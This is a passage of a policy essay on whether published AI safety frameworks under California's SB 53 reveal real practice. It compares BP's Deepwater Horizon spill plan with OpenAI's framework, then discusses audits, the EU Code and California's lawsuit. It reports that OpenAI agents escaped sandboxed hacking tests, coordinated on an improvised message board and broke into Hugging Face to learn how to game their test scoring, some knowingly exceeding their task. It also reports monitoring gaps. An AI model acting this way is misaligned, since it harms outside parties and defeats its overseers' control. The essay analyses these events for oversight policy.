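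A publication mandate can make plans less informative about practice. If a law like SB 53 leads all 100 companies to write something about testing, companies that test and companies that don't are equally likely to mention it, so the mention has a likelihood ratio of 1. Readers then have to check which details a company leaves out, such as which models it tests and who can stop a release. The Act's ban on false statements makes plans more informative, provided companies expect the state to enforce it.

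A long plan does not necessarily make up for weak clauses. Suppose a company published ten clauses, each of them independent evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, that it takes testing seriously. Together they would raise the probability that it does from 50 to about 76 percent. But if a consultant copied all ten from another client's plan, they would provide little more evidence than one clause.

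A clause is informative when careless companies would find it hard to publish. Almost any company can write that it takes testing seriously. If it writes instead that a named laboratory tested a named model in March and has published the results, the claim is specific enough to be proved wrong, and a reader can check it in a few minutes. It is also hard to fake, because the company would have to pay for the test or persuade the laboratory to lie. Specific wording isn't enough by itself, since a company can easily invent a precise figure if nobody can check it.

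### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010, an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon rig blew out. Eleven people died, and it took 87 days to stop the oil. BP had last revised its plan for such emergencies, the *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009), less than ten months earlier. The plan was more than 500 pages long and covered all of BP's operations in the Gulf.

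BP's plan was the kind that Clarke calls a fantasy document. In it, BP claimed it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, about six times the roughly 40,000 thought to be escaping by mid-June. But apart from drilling a relief well, which takes months, BP had "no available, tested technique" to stop a blowout in deep water, according to *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill.

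BP's rivals had made much the same claims. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2013), the record of a hearing on 15 June 2010, includes a comparison of BP's plan with those of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, said the five plans were 90 percent identical. Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee, said one firm, The Response Group, had written them all. BP and ExxonMobil both promised to "assemble a team of technical experts to respond to the situation" if they could not control the source of a spill.

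Four of the companies' plans listed walruses, which have not lived in the Gulf for 3 million years, among the animals to protect. Three gave a telephone number for the same expert, who had died in 2005. ExxonMobil's plan had nine pages on removing oil and 40 on dealing with the media, including 13 press releases drafted in advance.

Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, conceded that the walruses were an embarrassment but said the plans ought to look alike, because regulations prescribed much of the content and the companies shared boats, booms and skimmers. This reasonably explains the sections on equipment, but it also means that anyone adding up the five companies' claims would have counted some equipment five times. It does not explain why nobody had removed the walruses, and their presence suggests that nobody with local knowledge had read those pages closely.

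The companies' spill plans were so similar that a reader could not use them to tell the companies apart, even though their drilling practices may have differed a great deal. Tillerson told the committee that ExxonMobil would have used a different well design and a different cement, and would have tested the cement before going on. The heads of Chevron and Shell also said they would not have drilled the well as BP did. The executives had an obvious interest in saying so after the disaster, and Waxman was sceptical.

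The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had also approved all five plans, according to *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place* (Mufson and Eilperin, 2010) in the Washington Post. In the illustrative example, checking made the clause much more informative because it deterred false claims. Approval has that effect only if officials can recognise false claims. Staff at the agency told the inquiry that they had far less expertise than the industry. One thought that oil companies had ten times the agency's expertise, and two said that if the government had taken over the effort to stop the leak, they would have hired a major oil company to do it.

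BP estimated that the worst possible spill from this well was about 160,000 barrels a day, according to testimony by the regulator's head, Birnbaum, in *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*. Because that was below the 250,000 barrels a day in its regional plan, BP did not have to submit a separate plan for the well.

Unlike an AI company's framework, BP's document was written for a regulator, and it isn't clear how easily the public could have read it before the spill. The environmental group EDF linked to a copy that a writer had obtained in June 2010, then found another on the regulator's website but didn't know how long it had been there (EDF, 2010). If the document had been more widely published, a biologist might have noticed the walruses, but only a realistic exercise could have shown whether BP could recover 250,000 barrels a day.

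### OpenAI's framework and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its SB 53 plan, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026. Less than two months later, its models escaped from internal tests of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave its full account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report.

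| Subject | What OpenAI wrote in May | What OpenAI reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models it had released and, "in some cases", models it used internally | The main culprit was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release |
| Containment | "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" | The models were in a sandbox, but escaped through flaws that had been unknown |
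| Monitoring | "Environments are continuously monitored" | Monitors that read models' reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests |
| Response | Staff investigate and escalate possible incidents "as appropriate" | Staff saw warning signs in May and June but did not stop the tests |

OpenAI had a sandbox, which is an isolated computer environment, and it restricted egress, meaning it limited the sandbox's connections to the outside world. Its sentence about containment was therefore accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the sandbox would contain a model that was good at finding flaws.

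The gap in monitoring is more serious. OpenAI calculated that its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because it assumes the monitoring system OpenAI used in August, after it had learned from the incident. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking, but a monitor that only alerts staff need not have affected the results.

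Staff also missed earlier chances to intervene. Around 26 May, two days before OpenAI published the framework, an internal team noticed that an agent (a model working on its own) had reached the internet without permission and was exchanging messages with other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After a more serious alert on 5 July, OpenAI tightened its controls and resumed testing two days later. The managers handling that alert did not know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI did not detect the renewed activity until 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face.

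*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR with help from another research group, Redwood Research, is the most detailed outside account. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the test's automatic scoring. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some recognised that this was outside their task but carried on.

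### Whether a reader could have foreseen the gap

A careful reader in May had reasons to doubt that OpenAI supervised its internal tests closely. OpenAI wrote that its framework covered internal models only in some cases. It also wrote that it chose safeguards according to how it planned to release a model, which implies that an unreleased model might have fewer. It called its risk levels for losing control of a model largely "exploratory", and it did not say which internal tests it monitored or who could stop one. In February it had also admitted that its internal monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex was weak.

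Those passages justified asking OpenAI about its tests, but they were weak evidence of a gap. A developer that monitored every test might have written the same general sentences to keep its methods secret or to avoid a promise it could later break. Careful and careless developers both publish vague text, so a reader who took it as proof of carelessness would often have been wrong.

The attack was much harder to predict. One of the outside investigators titled a personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly described a separate escape, in which an unreleased model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, only the day before it admitted its role in the attack. This warning that its models could escape came too late to help. Outsiders did not have the best evidence of danger before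 July, which was the staff's observations in May and the alert in June.

### What other evidence adds

Outsiders first learned of the break-in on 16 July from its victim, Hugging Face, before OpenAI had traced it to its own models. OpenAI announced its involvement five days later. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other companies then demanded details, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not answer journalists' questions about the break-in. On 29 July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement, according to a later Fortune article (2026). If the models had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, nobody outside the company could have disclosed the attack first.

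Incident reports are usually more informative than plans because they describe particular events that other people may have witnessed. A company also has little reason to invent a failure that makes it look bad, so its admission of one is strong evidence. Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, but readers can still learn of the risk of a worse accident if companies report near misses. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill counted 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of a well in US waters in the Gulf of Mexico. Most did not become disasters, but a reader would have learned more about the risk from that record than from five plans with the same assurances. The commission recommended making detailed data on incidents and near misses public.

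Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, so outsiders cannot use California's public records law to find out whether OpenAI filed one about Hugging Face or what it contained. In a Carnegie study, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Developers send the state confidential summaries about internal use. These could cover the unreleased model behind the July attack, but the company itself writes them. Officials can learn more by asking questions. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California said the company had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. But the figure came from an investigation, which the state accused OpenAI of obstructing, so it doesn't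 show that the regular summaries would have revealed as much.

System cards report test results for particular models, and sometimes include admissions such as the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. They are often a better guide to practice than the framework, because the company has to describe what it did with one model rather than what it generally does. But developers publish them when they release a model. The research model that led the attack was not meant for release, so outsiders could not have learned about it from a system card.

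Employees can report what a company leaves out of these documents. Two women whose husbands died on the Deepwater Horizon told Congress about the men's last calls and emails. Michael Burgess, a congressman who heard them, said there seemed to have been a lot of concern about what was happening on the rig. A reader could not have learned of that concern from a 500-page plan. SB 53 gives some employees legal protection if they raise such concerns, as the commission proposed for offshore workers. But a worker has to recognise the danger and be willing to risk a career over it, and the people who saw the first signs at OpenAI may not have thought them serious enough to report outside the company. An outsider cannot infer much from the absence of whistleblowers, since staff may stay quiet because all is well or because they are afraid.

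Outside evaluators can examine records that a company would never publish. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. These records were far stronger evidence than any published document, but OpenAI controlled much of the process. The investigators spent six days on its premises. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI systems to analyse it, and those systems were often unreliable.

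The investigators wrote that they had considered whether harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting researchers in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. They also said they had disclosed anything important that OpenAI removed. When they complained that their data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied more and invited them back. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong still objected to the terms, and wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as American transport accident investigators.

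The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into what causes such failures and whether a company's remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Routine outside checks would be more useful to anyone who needs to judge a company before an accident, because these investigations would begin only afterwards.

### The plan as a baseline

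Defenders of published plans can accept that a plan is weak evidence of current practice and still argue that it is valuable, because outsiders can see when a company departs from what it has committed to in writing. On this view, a rating of promises such as SaferAI's would be useful even though it does not measure conduct, because a high score would mean that the company had given outsiders more to hold it to.

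xAI's limit on lying supports this argument. Because it named a public test and a maximum score, critics could object as soon as xAI released a model that exceeded it, without waiting for an accident or a leak.

BP's plan was a much poorer baseline. The company's figure of 250,000 barrels a day was precise, but nobody could see the gap between that claim and BP's real capacity until there was a spill. Congress used the figure to embarrass BP only after oil had been pouring into the Gulf for eight weeks. BP's American head, Lamar McKay, told the committee that the response on the water had been "pretty effective" and that the plans had been its foundation. The plan did not define success clearly enough to make that answer plainly wrong.

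OpenAI's framework was even less useful to outsiders. Most of its statements about testing were consistent with what happened in July, so comparing them with the August report reveals no obvious breach. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework was more useful because its conditions for halting development gave critics a specific argument, though not a conclusive one.

One more sentence could have made the legal framework a better baseline. If OpenAI had promised in May to monitor the reasoning of every model during every hacking test, it would in effect have admitted in its August report that it had broken the promise. An employee handling the June alert, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, could also have cited the sentence and asked why no monitor was running.

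## What required content, outside audits and enforcement add

OpenAI could have promised in May to monitor every hacking test, but no law required it to. A legislature could require such promises, filling gaps in what companies choose to write. Audits can find breaches that outsiders cannot see, such as monitors that were not running, and enforcement, such as a prosecutor's lawsuit, makes a breach more expensive. Governments have tried versions of all three, though rarely together.

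### Compulsory topics in Australia

Australia passed its own *Modern Slavery Act* in 2018, three years after Britain's, and specified what companies must report. A company with revenue of at least A$100 million a year must describe its structure, operations and supply chains, the risks of slavery in them, what it has done about those risks, and how it judges whether its actions work. A British company can comply by stating that it did nothing, but an Australian one would still have to describe its risks. The Australian government also keeps the statements on a public register, so campaigners do not have to build their own. As passed, the Act contained no fines.

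Many companies left out some of the required topics. The Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal charity, worked with several universities to grade the first statements of 102 companies that bought from industries with known problems, such as Malaysian rubber gloves and Thai seafood. Their report, *Paper Promises?* (2022), found that 77 percent had not addressed all the compulsory topics and 52 percent had missed obvious risks. *Broken Promises*, their follow-up on the second round of statements, found that 66 percent had not addressed all the compulsory topics and that companies had not carried out 56 percent of the improvements they had promised a year earlier.

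These failure rates are not directly comparable with the lower rate of 40 percent that campaigners found in Britain, because Australian companies have more requirements to meet. A fairer test would grade statements from both countries on one scale. Most of the British government's suppliers fell short of the basic standard on risk assessment and on measures of effectiveness. Australian law makes both subjects compulsory, which has very likely led more companies to write something about them. But the British and Australian researchers used different scales and chose different kinds of company, so their results cannot be used to measure the difference.

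There is even less evidence that Australian companies behave differently. About 27 percent of the companies in the first Australian study appeared to be taking some effective action, but the graders relied on the companies' own statements. John McMillan, who reviewed the Act for the government in 2023, found no hard evidence that it had yet brought meaningful change for people living in modern slavery. Comparing Australia with Britain is also difficult because some multinationals publish one statement for both countries, so Australia's list of required content may have improved their British reporting too.

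Requiring companies to report on the same topics every year was still useful, because it let researchers compare one year's promises with the next year's report and count the broken ones. Under a looser law, a company can avoid that comparison by reporting on different topics.

### What Europe's Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does more than list the topics a safety plan must cover. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties on all makers of the most capable models, and following the Code is an accepted way to show that they have met those duties. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, a company must divide the main risks into tiers defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must describe the safeguards for each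 tier and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

Some American plans would need rewriting to fit the Code. xAI's cyber threshold describes damage rather than a model's abilities, and Google DeepMind's "heightened risk of severe harm" is hard to measure. The Code also calls for independent outsiders to test a model, unless a similar model has already proved safe enough or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. But it does not set an acceptable level of risk, so two companies could define the same tier, find that their models had reached it, and make opposite decisions about release.

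The European and Californian rules also give the documents to different readers. Under the Code, the European Commission's AI Office receives the full framework and a report on each model. Companies have to publish only summaries, and only as far as these help people assess or reduce the risk. In California, the public gets the framework, while officials receive incident reports and summaries about internal use. European officials can therefore compare complete plans and ask questions about them, but journalists may see less in Europe than in California. Companies may write more frankly for a regulator than for the public.

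The Code has influenced OpenAI's legal framework, which covers the same four kinds of risk that every signatory of the Code must assess. One of them, harmful manipulation, cannot come from SB 53, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. The name of OpenAI's "Safety and Security Model Report" also comes from the Code. Anthropic's compliance framework covers manipulation too.

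Prescribed content therefore led companies to cover a subject they might otherwise have left out of their plans, but it had less effect on the substance of what they wrote. OpenAI's lack of tiers for manipulation seems at odds with the Code's requirement for measurable ones. It may be that nobody yet knows how to measure a model's power to manipulate people, in which case a stricter rule would have produced an arbitrary number.

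### Auditing a company against its own plan

Illinois was the first American state to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to the National Law Review. The law uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's. An outside auditor must check whether a large developer has complied with its own safety framework. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency receive the full report, and the public gets a redacted summary. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

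Audits help most where a company could break a clear promise without anyone noticing. In the earlier model, a company that expected outsiders to discover a breach only 10 percent of the time would keep a promise costing $20 million only if it would lose at least $195 million when caught. If an auditor raised the chance of discovery to 80 percent, a loss of about $24 million would be enough.

An audit might have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring. An auditor who asked for the monitoring records of ten internal tests, including a hacking test, would probably have found one set missing. But a yearly audit could easily have come too late, since the models attacked Hugging Face less than two months after OpenAI published the framework. If a gap opens at a random point in the year, the next yearly audit is on average six months away.

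Gallagher raises a more basic objection. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed the document to be easy to pass. A certificate would then show only that Anthropic had kept undemanding promises, and it could mislead readers who took "passed the audit" to mean "safe". Careful and careless companies would both pass, so the result would be almost worthless as evidence of how careful a company is.

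Audits could also lead companies to promise less. A company that expects an auditor to catch every departure from its plan has a stronger reason to leave out any promise it might not keep. An audit duty without a minimum standard might therefore give the public reliable information about very modest commitments. If the law sets a minimum standard but requires no audits, companies can promise things and not do them, as some Australian companies did.

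Much also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had long hired the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Smoke is easier to measure than an AI company's judgement, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But any audit firm that hopes an AI developer will hire it again would have much the same incentives as auditors under Gujarat's old system.

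California has written detailed rules on who may audit AI, but does not require AI developers to hire an auditor. Governor Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes their rules on independence. Auditors may not take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was materially responsible at the company for the matter under audit in the previous 12 months. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed for compliance with state law, although Newsom later ordered officials to speed up parts of the programme by about a year.

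These rules would stop an OpenAI safety manager from joining an audit firm in March and auditing the same safety work in June. But a company could still choose and pay its auditor, so the rules would leave in place the main incentive that the Gujarat experiment changed.

According to Mondaq, one of the new laws also lets a company use an audit to help limit its legal liability for harm caused by AI. That gives developers a reason to seek audits the state does not require. But it recreates the problem Krawiec described in corporate compliance, where companies gained legal protection from systems that looked effective. A developer seeking protection would prefer a lenient auditor, and a court might be unable to tell a lenient audit from a rigorous one.

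AB 1405's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. OpenAI supported both laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would meet that objection by requiring independent audits under one national standard.

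### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which its models got into outside systems. Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance. Both are much older than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names only these two laws on its first page, so the state did not bring a claim under SB 53.

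| Law | What the state has to show | What the state can seek |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company broke its own framework, failed to publish or report, or made a false statement about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | $2,500 per violation from each defendant, repayment, and orders to change the practice |
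| Public nuisance | Conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people | An order to end the nuisance |

Fines per violation are 400 times smaller under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53, but a company that has misled many people can face many violations. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. For a company that can easily pay SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, a court order on how it tests its models could be a heavier penalty.

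The complaint does allege, in its fourth paragraph, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but that paragraph doesn't identify the policies. The allegation is part of the state's argument that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. A later passage, quoted by Lansing (2026) in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, describes the case as an action to enforce consumer protection law and end a public nuisance.

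OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar escapes, which may be a good argument against treating OpenAI as uniquely careless. The charge of deception is separate, because it depends on whether what OpenAI told people was true. No court has ruled on either claim.

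In a deception case, a safety plan is evidence of what a company told the public, much like an advertisement. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead, but not that the company departed from a particular clause or intended to mislead anyone. The state could use OpenAI's sentence about continuous monitoring, because the company's monitors did not cover the hacking tests. OpenAI's promise to escalate incidents "as appropriate" would be of little use to a prosecutor under either law.

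SB 53 may therefore have an effect through older consumer laws, because it requires developers to make statements on ten subjects and those laws punish misleading statements. American privacy law developed in a similar way. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites to post a privacy policy but left most of the content to them, and the Federal Trade Commission has sued companies for deceiving customers by breaking their own policies. Attorneys general in states without a frontier AI law can also use consumer law in this way. In August, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026).

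No lawsuit under SB 53 itself appears to have been reported in the Act's first eleven months. One reason may be that its incident-reporting rules did not cover the year's largest incident. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The rule on deceptive models applies only outside an evaluation, and other rules apply only if there is death or injury. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories late in the legislative process to incidents that caused harm.

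OpenAI could still have violated other parts of the Act even though it had no duty to report. A developer must follow its framework whether or not anyone is hurt. But to prove a breach, the state would have to identify a definite clause in the framework that OpenAI broke. To prove a false statement, it would have to connect the statement to catastrophic risk and overcome the exemption for statements made in good faith. Bonta could avoid these difficulties by using consumer law. His choice does not show that a case under SB 53 would have failed, and the state could still bring one.

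### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI was the first major developer to ask California to change SB 53. In August 2026, it proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for signs of serious incidents during training and evaluation. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get round a developer's internal controls.

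The first proposal closely matches the Hugging Face attack. It would have required OpenAI to monitor its hacking tests, which the company's own framework did not. But the narrow definition would leave out a model that attacked only its developer's own computers, unless the second proposal covered it. A monitoring duty would also need a quality standard. Without one, a developer could claim to comply by installing a monitor that raised an alert only after a model had copied an entire database.

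Some people suspected OpenAI of wanting to hold back its rivals. Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), said competitors might not have the resources to absorb the cost. The proposal would have required them to buy monitoring that OpenAI, for the most part, already had.

How much the change would favour OpenAI depends on the kind of cost. Building a monitoring system is a one-off cost, which is a bigger burden for a small company than for a large one. The computing cost grows with use, and OpenAI put it at about 20 percent of the cost of running the monitored models. A smaller developer with similar technology would pay a similar proportion. Lawmakers could also limit the duty to companies above SB 53's revenue threshold, which would exempt start-ups but not a rival just above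 the threshold. The proposal could both favour OpenAI and reduce the risk of another attack, so the motive behind it is a poor guide to whether California should adopt it.

Several reports presented OpenAI's request as a reversal because the company had lobbied against SB 53. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more cautious, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom argued for harmonising state rules with federal and international ones and did not name the bill.

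Lawmakers could also amend SB 53 to restore provisions they removed. An earlier draft would have made developers publish their risk assessments for models used only inside the company. Under the final Act, developers instead send summaries to the state in confidence, according to the California State Assembly analysis. OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so the earlier draft would at least have let outsiders read a risk assessment covering models of that kind.

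Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits, though an audit might not have prevented the attack. Wiener has an interest in defending SB 1047, but his claim about coverage is plausible because the bill had more triggers for state action. Newsom's office replied that it had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed. On 18 September, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. His order also raised the possibility of placing state-approved auditors inside frontier AI companies.

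### The case for leaving the content open

A legislature can't write a good standard into law until somebody knows what a good standard is, and in frontier AI that knowledge quickly goes out of date. For example, Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge stopped being informative once its models passed most of them. If California had written those tests into SB 53, developers would have to keep running them until the legislature changed the law. Companies might also stop looking for better tests once they had satisfied the law.

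SB 53's one fixed technical number, its threshold for computing power, shows the difficulty. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the threshold will miss new models that reach the same abilities with less computing, while still covering older, inefficient ones. A state department must recommend updates every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

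States also lack the expertise to write good rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues observe in their Carnegie study that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. If the American regulator that approved BP's unrealistic spill plan had written the content of such plans itself, it might have put the same mistakes into law. A bad compulsory standard can do more damage than one company's bad plan because it affects every company at once.

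Rules that leave the content of safety plans to companies can also give lawmakers information for later rules. If five companies try five ways of containing a model and have to disclose the results, lawmakers can see which failed before requiring any of them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a first step of this kind, and want California to become better able to evaluate models and check companies' claims. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the study, has argued that it may be a strength that the Act prescribes so little, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher disagrees with Ball but accepts part of this argument.

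Carnegie discloses that two prominent contributors have since joined companies that the law regulates. Ball now works at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the group behind the report that shaped SB 53, now works at Anthropic. Another contributor, Michael Chen, moved to the California office that receives incident reports. These moves do not refute the argument, since anyone can check its reasons, but they illustrate how few people understand both the technology and the policy, and how often the companies employ them.

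The claim about evidence is the weakest part of the argument. The state was supposed to learn about serious risks through SB 53, but the most important incident so far fell outside the law's reporting rules. Officials and the public learned about it from the companies involved. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. The Reason Foundation, which broadly favours the narrow approach, also fears that quarterly risk summaries may become a formality that companies file even when nothing has changed. Lawmakers can learn from open rules only if companies have to report what went wrong and officials study the reports.

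### Who could write a minimum standard

The Midas Project wants an independent body to set minimum standards for safety plans. Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers should probably not write the technical details, but thinks the companies have shown that they should not write them either. Her model is American accounting, where the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, writes the rules for companies' accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board. A company therefore cannot choose its own definition of profit and then ask an auditor to confirm its figures.

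An expert body could revise a test in weeks, without waiting for a legislature, so her proposal resolves much of the objection about speed. It would also give auditors a standard that the company had not written, which addresses the objection to auditing thin plans. A common rule might make companies more willing to accept burdensome precautions, because their competitors would have to take them too. Anthropic gave the lack of such a rule as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

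Accounting is an encouraging example but an easier problem. An auditor can compare a company's reported cash with its bank statement, and accountants had generations of practice before they wrote common rules. Nobody has a comparable record for the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. The new body would also need staff who understand frontier models, and many people with that knowledge work for the companies, own shares in them or may want to join them.

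Gallagher mentions another design, proposed by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which the government would define the results it wanted and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. Competition might produce better methods, but if developers could choose among the bodies, they would be tempted to pick the least demanding one. California's new scheme for approving verification organisations is a small step in this direction, though no developer has to use them.

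The disagreement is narrower for some parts of a plan than for others. In SaferAI's comparison, the best published text was much stronger on governance than on analysing risk. A standards body could therefore start by requiring each plan to name the person who can stop a release, the internal models it covers and the tests the company monitors. Those requirements would not go out of date when a new model appeared. The body could set thresholds for dangerous abilities later, when researchers knew better how to measure those abilities.

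New York may be able to try this first, because the office that will oversee its RAISE Act could require a named decision-maker without waiting for the legislature or for agreement on how much risk is acceptable.
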